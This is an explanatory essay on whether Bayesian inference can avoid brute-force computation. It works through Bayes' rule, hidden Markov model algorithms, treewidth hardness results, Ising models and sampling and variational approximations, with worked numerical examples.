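# Bayesian inference and brute-force computing: do some tasks inherently need very high compute?

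## The question and the argument behind it

Bayesian inference is a method for updating the probabilities of hypotheses when new evidence arrives. Brute-force computing means solving a problem by checking or simulating every possibility, without using the problem's structure to skip most of them. People who think about artificial intelligence disagree over how far good inference can replace brute force, and therefore over how much computing power an intelligent machine needs.

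On one view, intelligence is mostly good probabilistic inference, clever methods let such inference run with little computing, and ordinary hardware will supply whatever is still missing as it gets faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on AI shaped much of this debate, has suggested that the 286, a personal-computer chip from 1982, might be enough for human-level intelligence. On the opposing view, some tasks need enormous amounts of computing however clever the method. People often cite Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of this view, though the essay makes a historical claim, that general methods given more and more computing have tended to win.

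### Compute, training and running

Compute is the number of elementary operations a calculation takes, or the number a machine performs per second. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s means FLOP per second.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), a blog post arguing against the idea that an AI could improve itself many-fold within days, estimates that a high-end graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. It estimates that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took perhaps 10^25 FLOP. At these rough figures, one such GPU would need 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years, to do that much arithmetic.

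Training sets a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly adjusting them against a large body of data. Running the finished model takes far less computation. For each short piece of text, a simple neural network needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With 100 billion parameters, that is 2 × 10^11 FLOP, which the same GPU could in theory do 5,000 times a second. Real speeds are lower because fetching the parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. A home computer can therefore be enough to run a model for some task, yet fall short by many orders of magnitude of what training it requires. Engineers also call running a model "inference", which is unrelated to Bayesian inference and often causes confusion.

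### Bayes' rule, and why listing everything fails

A car has dim headlights, and we want to know the probability that its battery is flat. Suppose that one in ten cars of this age has a flat battery, that a flat battery dims the lights nine times out of ten, and that two in ten cars with a good battery have dim lights for other reasons. Out of 100 cars, 10 have a flat battery, and 9 of those have dim lights. The other 90 have a good battery, and 18 of those have dim lights. Of the 27 cars with dim lights, 9 have a flat battery, so seeing dim lights raises the probability of a flat battery from one in ten to one in three.

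Bayes' rule is that calculation in symbols. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*,

$P(h|e) = \dfrac{P(e|h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$

Here P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence (10%). P(*e*|*h*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true (90%). The result, P(*h*|*e*), is the posterior. The denominator, P(*e*), is the total probability of seeing the evidence under all the hypotheses, which is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The calculation takes two multiplications, an addition and a division.

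A real mechanic has to consider more than one possible fault. A corroded cable also dims the lights, and if the mechanic finds one, it explains the symptom and makes a flat battery less likely, even though nobody has examined the battery. So the mechanic can't, in general, update the probability of each fault separately. A hypothesis has to describe the state of the whole car, such as "battery flat and cable fine" or "battery fine and cable corroded". Two parts that can each be fine or faulty have four combinations, three parts have eight, and *n* yes-or-no unknowns have 2^*n*. The sum P(*e*) runs over all of them.

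The work grows exponentially, doubling with each extra unknown. The table gives the time needed to try every combination at 10^15 operations per second. It assumes one operation per combination, though a real check would take more.

| Yes-or-no unknowns | Combinations | One GPU | A million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 10^18 | 19 minutes | a thousandth of a second |
| 80 | about 10^24 | 38 years | 20 minutes |
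| 100 | about 10^30 | 40 million years | 40 years |
| 120 | about 10^36 | 42 trillion years | 42 million years |

Even a small picture, ten dots wide and ten dots high with each dot black or white, has a hundred unknowns. The table also shows that a million times the hardware can handle only twenty more unknowns. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would take forty years to achieve that gain, so anyone who has to list all the hypotheses can't rely on better hardware.

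The number of hypotheses does not by itself determine how much computation Bayesian updating needs. If a coin may be biased to any degree, every number between 0 and 1 is a possible probability of heads, so there are infinitely many hypotheses. Yet with a standard choice of prior, called a Beta distribution, the counts of heads and tails fix the entire posterior, and each toss only requires adding 1 to one of them. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology*, a critical blog post, gives this as a case where updating takes almost no computation. It also considers Solomonoff induction, which applies the same Bayes' rule to a prior spread over all computable explanations of the data, favouring those that a shorter program can express. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, however fast it is.

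### Four premises

The optimistic view needs more than Bayes' rule, then. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Ideal reasoning under uncertainty is Bayesian inference.
2. A computer can carry out such inference, exactly or nearly, for far less than it would cost to go through every hypothesis.
3. This holds for the tasks that make up intelligence, such as seeing, planning, using language and doing science.
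4. Improvements in ordinary hardware close whatever gap remains.

If all four are true, no task that belongs to intelligence needs very high compute for long. No single text states all four. They are a reconstruction from essays and forum posts whose writers typically defend one or two of them, and some of those writers would reject the conclusion. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is a good example. It describes brains and artificial neural networks as having arrived at the same solution, approximate Bayesian inference, which sounds like support for the optimist. But its moral is nearly the reverse. To have much power over the future, an agent must predict what its actions will lead to, for that it needs a good model of the world, and learning such a model is expensive. On this account the approximate method is the one with the large bill. (It is still vastly cheaper than enumeration,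 so premise 2 survives, and the trouble falls on premise 4.)

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The first matters less, because a task would still need little compute if a non-Bayesian method could solve it efficiently. The words "or nearly" in the second premise need care, because an approximation that is good enough for a spam filter may be useless for a proof. The third premise is about scope, and efficient inference for cars and coins is little evidence about chess or the weather unless those problems have similar structure. How much faster hardware helps depends on the kind of gap. Ten doublings of speed are enough if the best method is a thousand times too slow, but they add only ten unknowns if the compute required doubles with each one.

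Some critics of the idea that AI might become dangerous have argued that AI will remain weak because the computation needed for many problems grows steeply with their size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes this. The essay grants that for many algorithms a problem only a few times larger can become completely intractable, but argues that the critics ignore additional resources, constant factors (one method may be a million times faster than another even if their running times grow at the same rate) and the possibility that a small advantage in intelligence brings disproportionately large benefits. That seems right, since a machine doesn't have to solve the hardest cases of a problem perfectly to do better at it than people do. But this only answers the claim that AI must be weak, and someone could accept the answer and still expect strong AI to need a great deal of compute.

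### The ideal and its price

Part of the case for premise 1 is that people who break the rules of probability can accept bets that are sure to lose them money. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 50%. They should think 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend £1.10 and get back £1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes such arguments as a practical test of self-defeat that extends the justification of the laws of deductive logic to the laws of reasoning from evidence.

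Yudkowsky (2018), in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, defends the Bayesian ideal without claiming that anyone can compute it. He compares it to the Carnot cycle, a theoretical heat engine that nobody can build. No real engine can beat it, and engineers learn from it where their own designs lose heat. Similarly, he argues, no other way of updating on the evidence has a higher expected score for accuracy than the Bayesian one, whether or not anyone can compute the Bayesian update. He also gives the example of a maze, which has a shortest path even if the person inside can't find it. A walker with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the left wall, and breaking that rule once to take a turn that really is shorter may leave them going round in circles. So the best procedure for someone with limited means needn't closely resemble the ideal, even step by step.

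*Against strong bayesianism* (2020) attacks the ideal on this point. A perfect Bayesian reasoner has to include every way the universe could be among its hypotheses, and to update on a piece of evidence, it has to work out how each of those universes develops until the evidence appears. The essay argues that this is a different kind of activity from thinking, and that studying it need not teach us much about thinking. It compares the reasoner to Blockhead, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. If the table held the best action for every sequence of inputs up to a million years long, the machine would behave like a superintelligence for a million years, but nobody would study it to find out how to build one. Greco (2025) makes a similar but narrower point in *Humility and Complexity*, arguing that only an ideally rational agent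 that already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs could follow the rule that no coherent hypothesis should get a probability of zero.

These positions are less opposed than they sound. Yudkowsky's law can hold for every reasoner and still be a poor guide to building one, much as Carnot's theorem applies to every heat engine but doesn't determine what an engine costs. Granting premise 1 does little to settle the question of compute, because the premise determines the right answer but not how many operations it takes to reach it.

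It is easy to slide from the one to the other, as an exchange on an internet forum in about 2015 illustrates. One participant maintained that Bayesian inference, in its various forms, had already settled the mathematics of general learning, that recent advances in AI came almost entirely from making neural networks bigger, and that the remaining task was to scale up efficiently. Another replied that this was too vague to be a specific claim, because "Bayesian inference" covers dozens of types of algorithm, built for different tasks, on different assumptions and with different structures. The sceptic argued that one might as well have declared all the mathematics done once the theory of universal computation existed and the first digital computers were working. The sceptic saw the same confidence in the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of AI research, who had expected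 ten people to make major advances in a couple of months.

The sceptic argued partly from never having seen a model generate realistic images or speech, and models now do both. This progress supports scaling, but it came with new model designs as well as far larger training runs, so it hardly shows that the methods were complete in 2015 or that they need little compute. The optimist also thought compute mattered, and argued that even a finished design for a general AI would be of little use if it needed a billion-dollar supercomputer to run at human speed. In the optimist's view, such a system would take decades to educate, and the first design would almost certainly be wrong, so researchers would need to be able to make many attempts.

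When pressed on the comparison with 1956, the optimist answered that the mathematics of learning had taken longer to work out than the theory of computation, and that efficient approximations had taken even longer and were still being developed. But this answer depends on premise 2, that efficient approximations exist, which doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Whether they exist depends on the structure of the particular problem. For some problems, that structure allows even the exact answer to be found with little compute.

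## Dynamic programming: when exact inference is cheap

The sum over hypotheses in Bayes' rule can have an enormous number of terms, but those terms often share most of their factors. A program can avoid nearly all the computation by computing each shared part once and reusing the stored result. This is dynamic programming, and it is easiest to see in a chain of events over time.

### Inferring the weather from ice creams

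Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, teach the method with a toy problem that Jason Eisner invented in 2002. A climatologist in the year 2799 has no weather records for Baltimore in the summer of 2020, but finds Eisner's diary, which lists how many ice creams he ate each day. Each day was either hot or cold, and the climatologist wants to infer which from the diary.

The model for this kind of problem is a hidden Markov model. At each time step, the system is in one of *N* unobserved states and produces an observation. The model's parameters are the probability $\pi_j$ of starting in state *j*, the probability $a_{ij}$ of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and the probability $b_j(o)$ of observing *o* in state *j*. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, and that each observation depends only on the state at that moment.

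In the example, the first day is hot with probability 0.8. After a hot day, the next day is hot with probability 0.6, and after a cold day, it is hot with probability 0.5. On hot days Eisner eats one, two or three ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and on cold days with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The diary entries for the three days are 3, 1 and 3.

Three days allow eight weather sequences. The probability of hot, cold, hot together with those diary entries is (0.8 × 0.4) × (0.4 × 0.5) × (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.0128. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the sum of eight such products. With *N* states and *T* steps, the sum has *N*^*T* terms, one for each path through the states.

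To shorten the sum, let $\alpha_t(j)$ be the total probability of all the paths that are in state *j* at step *t*, together with the first *t* observations. At the first step there is only one such path for each state:

$\alpha_1(j) = \pi_j\, b_j(o_1)$

Any path that is in state *j* at a later step *t* was in some state *i* one step before. Consider all the paths that came through *i*. They may differ in everything that happened earlier, but because of the model's two assumptions they all end with the same two factors, $a_{ij}$ and $b_j(o_t)$. Those factors can go outside the sum, just as *ac* + *bc* = (*a* + *b*)*c*. What stays inside is the total for all the paths that reach *i* at step *t* − 1, and the program already has that number in store. Adding up over the possible states *i* gives

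$\alpha_t(j) = \sum_{i} \alpha_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij}\, b_j(o_t)$

The denominator is the sum of the totals for all the states at the last step. This method is called the forward algorithm, and for the diary it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

| Day | Ice creams | Total for hot | Total for cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | (0.32 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.0404 | (0.32 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.069 |
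| 3 | 3 | (0.0404 × 0.6 + 0.069 × 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.023496 | (0.0404 × 0.4 + 0.069 × 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.005066 |

The last row adds up to 0.028562, the same total as the eight separate products. The probability that the third day was hot is therefore 0.023496 / 0.028562, or about 82%.

The saving hardly matters with eight paths. With 10 states and 20 time steps, there are 10^20 paths, but the forward algorithm needs only about 2,000 multiplications because it combines 10 old totals with 10 new states at each step. If a computer does 10^14 operations a second and needs only one per path, which is a generous assumption, enumeration takes 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. With 30 steps, enumeration takes 10^16 seconds, or over 300 million years, while the forward algorithm needs about 3,000 multiplications. A computer ten times as fast could enumerate the paths for 21 steps in twelve days, rather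 than 20.

### The best single path

The forward algorithm adds up all the paths. Often people want to know which one path is the most probable, for example which sequence of words best explains a recording of speech. The Viterbi algorithm answers that question with the same table, but it keeps the largest of the incoming products for each state where the forward algorithm adds them:

$v_t(j) = \max_{i}\, v_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij}\, b_j(o_t)$

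It also stores which previous state gave the maximum. On day 2, the best path ending in a hot day scores 0.32 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0384, and the best path ending in a cold day scores 0.32 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.064. On day 3, the best path ending in a hot day comes through the cold one and scores 0.064 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0128, and no path ending in a cold day scores higher. Following the stored choices backwards gives hot, cold, hot. (Jurafsky and Martin's draft gives hot, hot, hot as the best sequence, but with their numbers that path scores only 0.0092.) The best path accounts for 0.0128 / 0.028562, or about 45%, of the total, so even the most probable sequence is more likely to be wrong than right.

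Both algorithms take time proportional to *T* × *N*^2. The *N*^2 factor matters little with ten states but becomes a problem with a million, and people have tried for decades to get rid of it. Backurs and Tzamos (2016), in *Improving Viterbi is Hard*, explain why these attempts have had little success. They start with the problem of finding the lightest triangle in a network with weighted links, which nobody can solve much faster than by trying every case. They then build a hidden Markov model whose best path traces out that triangle. A much faster Viterbi algorithm would therefore also find triangles much faster, and would overturn a standard conjecture about shortest routes in networks. The result applies to models in which any state can follow any other. If each state can lead to only a few others, the running time falls in proportion to the number of possible moves.

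### From chains to networks

The same trick works when the variables don't form a chain. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows to it from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Each variable also has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In the example of the car with dim headlights, arrows run from the battery and the cable to the lights. To get the probability of any complete state of the car, we take the entry that matches that state from each table and multiply them together.

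Variable elimination removes the variables one at a time. The program picks a variable, multiplies all the tables that include it, sums the product over that variable's possible values, and stores the sums as a new table over its remaining neighbours. It repeats this until only the variable of interest is left. The forward algorithm is the special case that eliminates the days in order.

The amount of computation depends on the size of the new tables, because a table over *k* yes-or-no neighbours has 2^*k* entries. Creating the table also makes those neighbours all neighbours of each other. A bad order can make the computation infeasible. Suppose one central variable is linked directly to fifty others that are not linked to each other. Eliminating the central variable first creates a table with 2^50 entries, about a thousand trillion, whereas eliminating the fifty outer variables first creates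 fifty tables of two entries each.

*BEEM* (2012), a paper on running the method with external memory, gives the usual measure, called the induced width or treewidth. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of remaining neighbours that any variable has when it is removed. The treewidth is the smallest width over all orders.

A tree has treewidth 1 because a variable at the tip of a branch has only one neighbour, and removing it leaves a smaller tree. In a ring, every variable has two neighbours. Removing one joins its neighbours to each other, which leaves a ring with one variable fewer, so the treewidth is 2. In a square grid with *n* variables on each side, removing variables row by row links each one to a frontier that runs the whole width of the grid. No order does better, so the treewidth is *n*. If the network has arrows, we first link any two parents of the same variable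 and then ignore the directions. In the car example, this links the battery to the cable, which are rival explanations of the dim lights.

| Network of yes-or-no variables | Treewidth | Combinations at the costliest step |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of any size | 1 | 4 |
| Ring of any size | 2 | 8 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 10 | about 2,000 |
| 30 × 30 grid | 30 | about 2 billion |
| 1,000 × 1,000 grid | 1,000 | about 10^301 |

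The ten-by-ten picture of black or white dots has about 10^30 possible states. If each dot depends directly only on the dots next to it, variable elimination has to go through at most about 2,000 combinations for each of the hundred dots. That is at most about 200,000 in total, which any computer on sale can get through in a fraction of a second.

Variable elimination answers one question at a time, while belief propagation finds the posterior of every variable in a tree in two sweeps. The first sweep passes a small table along each link from the tips towards the centre, and the second passes tables back out. Multiplying the tables that arrive at a variable gives its posterior. In the diary example, the forward totals are one sweep, and they give a 63% probability that the second day was cold, based on the first two entries. The backward sweep adds the third entry. Its three ice creams suggest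 a hot third day, which is slightly more likely after a hot second day, so the probability that the second day was cold falls to 60%. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) gives the running time on a tree as linear, so a network with twice as many variables takes about twice as long. For networks with loops, standard software groups the variables into clusters that form a tree and passes tables between the clusters. The running time is still linear in the size of the network, but exponential in its treewidth.

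So for any model shaped like a chain or a tree, clever methods make exact inference fast enough for an ordinary computer.

### What the method can't do

*The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as filling in a large sudoku or a school timetable. "Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

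Exact inference is probably harder still, because it involves counting solutions as well as finding one. For example, suppose we toss three fair coins, A, B and C, and want the probability that A or B lands heads and B or C lands heads. Both conditions hold in all four cases where B is heads, and in the one case where B is tails and A and C are heads, so the probability is 5/8. Finding one solution is easy, because three heads satisfies any set of conditions that doesn't contain a "not". But Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting the solutions is intractable even for conditions this simple. For most of the restricted kinds of conditions he studied, approximating the count is intractable too.

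These results concern worst-case networks, but the textbook page *Probabilistic Inference* notes that real networks often have structure that a program can exploit. Low treewidth is one such structure, and researchers have asked whether any others would work as well.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argue in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that no general method can be efficient without bounded treewidth. Their proof turns constraint problems into networks. In these problems, each variable has to take a value and certain pairs of values can't go together, as in colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ. The network has a node for each variable, with all values equally likely, and a node for each constraint, which is true if the two variables satisfy it. Further nodes combine the constraints with "and", so the last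 node has a probability above zero of being true only if the problem has a solution.

The difficult part is building this network without making its treewidth much larger than the puzzle's. A single "and" node with every constraint as a parent would make it much larger, so the three researchers instead place many small "and" nodes along the tree of clusters, which adds at most three to the treewidth. A fast inference method for networks of large treewidth would then also solve constraint problems of large treewidth quickly. The computer scientist Dániel Marx had already shown that a fast method for those problems would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

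So their result relies on that hypothesis, which is that deciding whether a formula with *n* yes-or-no variables has a solution takes at least *c*^*n* steps, for some constant *c* greater than 1, when each condition in the formula involves three variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A method whose running time grew faster than any fixed power of *n* but slower than any exponential would refute the hypothesis but not P ≠ NP. Kwisthout (2015) extends the result to finding the most probable explanation, which is the problem the Viterbi algorithm solves for chains.

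Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag left open whether networks of some special shape might allow fast inference despite high treewidth. One such shape is a planar network, which can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, largely settle the question for networks whose links have no direction. They show that for any family of these networks whose treewidth grows without limit, some choice of numbers in the tables makes inference slow, even if the networks are planar and every variable has only two values. Their proof relies on an assumption closely related to P ≠ NP that researchers find about equally believable. For networks that aren't planar, they also needed an unproved hypothesis about how large a grid any network of high treewidth must contain. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) have since proved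 that hypothesis in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*.

Low treewidth may be uncommon, and it can be hard to recognise. *Phase Transition of Tractability* finds that randomly generated networks lose their bounded treewidth while they still have few links. A grid, for example, can have high treewidth even though none of its variables has more than four neighbours. According to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), even estimating a network's treewidth is NP-hard.

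### A million pixels

Suppose a noisy camera takes a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Each pixel in the true scene is black or white, and neighbouring pixels tend to match. Enumeration would have to go through 2^1,000,000 possible scenes. Variable elimination reduces this to about 2^1000 combinations at the largest step. That is still far too many to compute, since 2^1000 is about 10^301 and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

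Memory runs out long before that. At four bytes an entry, the table for a grid 30 pixels wide takes about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card, but a grid 40 pixels wide needs over 4 terabytes. *A Scheme for Approximating Probabilistic Inference* (2013) gives memory as the reason why elimination is unsuitable for networks of large width. A cleverer program may not avoid this. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives evidence, which depends on a recent conjecture, that exact inference without random choices needs memory exponential in the treewidth.

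Some problems on this grid are still easy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed only that some numbers in the tables make a grid hard, and other numbers may not. For example, the method of graph cuts can find the single most probable scene. It treats the picture as a network of pipes between a "black" terminal and a "white" one. Each pixel has a pipe to each terminal, whose width is the strength of the camera's evidence for that colour, and a pipe to each neighbour, whose width is the strength of their tendency to match. Cutting the set of pipes with the smallest total width that separates the two terminals divides the pixels into black and white in the most probable way. Fast algorithms for finding that set have existed for decades. The method is exact only if neighbouring pixels tend to match rather than differ, since a pipe can't have negative width. It also doesn't compute how probable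 the best scene is.

The other escape does compute the whole sum. In the Ising model, which physicists devised to study magnets, each pixel *v* has a value $x_v$ of +1 or −1, and the probability of a complete picture is

$P(x) = \dfrac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{\{v,w\}} J_{vw}\, x_v x_w\Big)$

The inner sum runs over neighbouring pairs, and a positive $J_{vw}$ makes the pair tend to match. *Z* is the sum of the exponential over all 2^*N* pictures and serves as the denominator in Bayes' rule. The formula has no terms for single pixels, which physicists would call an external field. *Efficient Exact Inference in Planar Ising Models* (2008) describes how to compute *Z* on any planar network with a method based on work by Kasteleyn and Fisher in the 1960s. Each picture and its negative together correspond to one way of pairing off all the nodes of a second planar network along its links. The total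 weight of these pairings can be computed from the determinant of a matrix. A determinant is also a sum of exponentially many terms, but the row-by-row elimination taught in algebra computes it quickly.

*Learning Planar Ising Models* (2015) puts the computation at about *n*^1.5 steps if the program exploits the many zeros in the matrix. For a million pixels, that is on the order of 10^9 steps, which a home computer can manage, while the general method needs 10^301. *Tractable Minor-free Generalization of Planar Zero-field Ising Models* (2019) also gives about *n*^1.5 steps for drawing exact random samples from the model.

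This method works only without a field. *Inference and Sampling of $K_{33}$-free Ising Models* (2018) notes that without one, a picture and its negative always have equal probability. Every pixel is then black with probability one half, and the only interesting questions are about how pixels relate, such as whether two neighbours match. A camera's reading of a pixel is evidence about that pixel alone, which is a field. Linking every pixel to one additional variable could represent the readings, but on a large grid those links have to cross others, so the network is no longer planar and the method fails. The noisy photograph therefore has a fast exact method for finding its most probable scene, but no known one for computing the posterior probability of each pixel.

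### Bellman's curse of dimensionality

Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, wanted it for planning. A planner with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 plans to compare. Bellman's method works backwards from the end and stores, for every state *s* and every step *t*, the best total reward $V_t(s)$ that the planner can expect from there on:

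$V_t(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the sum averages over the possible next states *s*′. The computation time is proportional to the number of steps, as in the forward algorithm, so planning twice as far ahead only doubles the time.

The table needs an entry for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables the planner has to track. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. A robot arm with one joint that can take 100 positions has 100 states. An arm with six such joints has 100^6, or 10^12, and if the speed of each joint matters too, at 100 levels each, it has 10^24. Hidden Markov models have the same problem. A machine with a hundred parts that may each be working or broken has 2^100 states, so the *N*^2 in the running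 time becomes 2^200.

According to *Bucket Elimination* (2013), the known difficulty with dynamic programming is that it takes exponential time and memory unless the induced width is small. In planning, this width is often large, even if each variable directly affects only one or two others at a time, because the effects spread from step to step until the value of an action depends on nearly all the variables together. A table of these values would need a million times the memory to cover three more of a robot's joints, even if it ignored their speeds.

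## Approximate inference: sampling and training in advance

A planner who can't store a table of 10^24 values can still try some plans at random and see how they turn out. Premise 2 allows this, because it requires only that a computer carry out Bayesian inference "exactly or nearly". An approximate method computes a small part of the sum over hypotheses, or replaces the posterior with a simpler formula that resembles it.

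### The error of a random sample

The Monte Carlo method can estimate the probability that the earlier machine, with its hundred parts and 2^100 possible states, fails within a year. A program goes through the parts in order, draws at random whether each one breaks, and then checks whether the machine as a whole still works. It repeats this *N* times and reports the fraction of runs in which the machine failed.

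Let $X_i$ be 1 if the machine fails in run *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the true probability of failure. Each $X_i$ has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent quantities add up, so the total over *N* runs has variance *Np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *N* divides its variance by *N*^2, and the square root of the result is the typical error of the estimate:

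$\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N}} \le \dfrac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$

With 10,000 runs, the typical error is at most half a percentage point. This error doesn't depend on the number of parts, so a machine with a million parts takes longer to simulate once but needs no more runs. Simulating a hundred-part machine 10,000 times takes a million random draws, while enumeration would go through 10^30 states.

Each further decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many runs. Estimating the probability of a rare event also takes many runs. If the machine fails once in a million years, 10,000 runs will almost certainly show no failures, and getting within 10% of the true probability takes about 10^8 runs. For quantities other than yes-or-no events, the error is σ/√*N*, where σ measures how much the quantity varies from run to run and may grow with the number of unknowns.

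### What evidence does to sampling

Those runs are predictions made before anyone has looked at the machine. To get a posterior, the program must also use evidence. In rejection sampling, it throws away every run whose simulated observations differ from the real ones, and treats the rest as draws from the posterior. For the ice-cream diary, it would simulate three days of weather and eating, and keep the run only if Eisner ate 3, 1 and 3 ice creams. Those entries have a probability of 0.028562, so it would keep about one run in 35.

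In general, if the evidence has probability P(*e*), the program needs an average of 1/P(*e*) runs to keep one. Each day of diary entries multiplies the probability by a little under a third, so 23 days of entries have a probability of about 10^-12, and keeping one run takes about 10^12 tries. At a hundred operations per run, a graphics card that does 10^15 operations a second finishes these in a tenth of a second. For 46 days, the probability is about 10^-24, and the same card needs about 3,000 years to produce one run that is kept. The forward algorithm computes the exact answer for those 46 days with about 200 multiplications.

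Rejection sampling becomes less efficient as evidence accumulates. A program also can't always work out in advance how many runs it will need. The number is finite only if the result has a probability above zero, and Dagum and Chavez note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (1993) that deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

One remedy is to keep every run and weight it by how probable it makes the evidence. Particle filters do this for systems that change over time, such as a robot moving through a building. The program keeps a thousand guesses, called particles, at the robot's position. At each step, it moves every particle as the robot might have moved and weights it by the probability of the latest sensor reading at that position. It then draws a new thousand from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that good guesses appear several times and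 poor ones disappear.

This works well for a position on a floor plan, which is only two numbers, but it breaks down when there are many numbers to estimate. Suppose each of *d* quantities has its own sensor, and a particle has a one in ten chance of being close to any one reading. Its chance of being close to all of them is 10^-*d*. Out of a million particles, about one fits six readings, and almost certainly none fits twenty. The least bad particle then gets nearly all the weight, and the program fills its memory with copies of one guess that is probably wrong. If the quantities don't affect each other, using a separate filter for each avoids this collapse, but this solution again relies on structure in the problem.

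### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from any state and changes it a little at a time, so that in the long run it visits each state in proportion to its posterior probability. For the noisy photograph of a million pixels, the program picks a pixel at random and proposes flipping it, which would turn the current scene *x* into a new scene *y*. If *y* is at least as probable as *x*, the program makes the change. Otherwise, it makes the change with probability P(*y*)/P(*x*). Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the program never needs the sum over 2^1,000,000 scenes. The ratio depends only on the camera's reading of that pixel and on its four neighbours, so computing it takes only a handful of operations.

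To see why the chain visits scenes with the right frequencies, suppose *y* is more probable than *x*, and let *r* be the chance of picking the one pixel where they differ. If the chain already visits scenes in the right proportions, it moves from *x* to *y* at the rate P(*x*) × *r*. It moves back at the rate P(*y*) × *r* × P(*x*)/P(*y*), which is also P(*x*) × *r*. The two flows balance, so the proportions stay the same. From any starting scene, the chain approaches these proportions, provided it can get from any scene to any other.

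The time this takes is the mixing time, and it can be very long. One example is the Ising model of the last section on a grid 30 pixels wide, with no camera readings and a strong tendency for neighbours to match ($J_{vw}$ = 1). Nearly all the probability is split equally between scenes that are almost entirely black and scenes that are almost entirely white. To get from one kind to the other by flipping single pixels, the chain has to pass through scenes that are part black and part white, with a border between them. Each mismatched pair along the border makes a scene e^2 times less probable, so a scene with a straight border across the middle is e^60, or about 10^26, times less probable than a uniform one. A chain that starts in the black scenes will in practice stay there. The first pixel will be black in nearly all its samples, although the true probability is one half, and the output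 will show no sign of the error.

Physicists have solved this particular case with moves that flip whole clusters of pixels at once. The chain also mixes quickly without these moves if the camera gives a clear reading of every pixel. But there is no general method for finding such moves, and running many chains in parallel doesn't make any one of them mix faster.

### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into one of fitting. The program chooses a family of simple distributions *q*, such as those that treat all the unknowns as independent, and adjusts the numbers in *q* to make it resemble the posterior as closely as possible. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

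$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_h q(h)\,\ln\dfrac{q(h)}{P(h|e)}$

which is zero only if the two are identical. The posterior's unknown denominator adds the same constant for every *q*, so the program can minimise the divergence without knowing it. This is often much faster than sampling.

Running the program longer can't produce a better approximation than the best member of the family. Suppose the evidence about the car with dim headlights leaves two possibilities, each with probability one half: either the battery is flat and the cable is fine, or the cable is corroded and the battery is fine. A *q* that treats the two faults as independent and gives each a probability of one half would put a quarter of its weight on "both faulty" and a quarter on "neither". The evidence has ruled those out, so the divergence is infinite. The best independent *q* puts all its weight on one of the two real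 possibilities, with a divergence of ln 2. The program would therefore give the mechanic one fault as certain, either the flat battery or the corroded cable, depending on where the fitting began.

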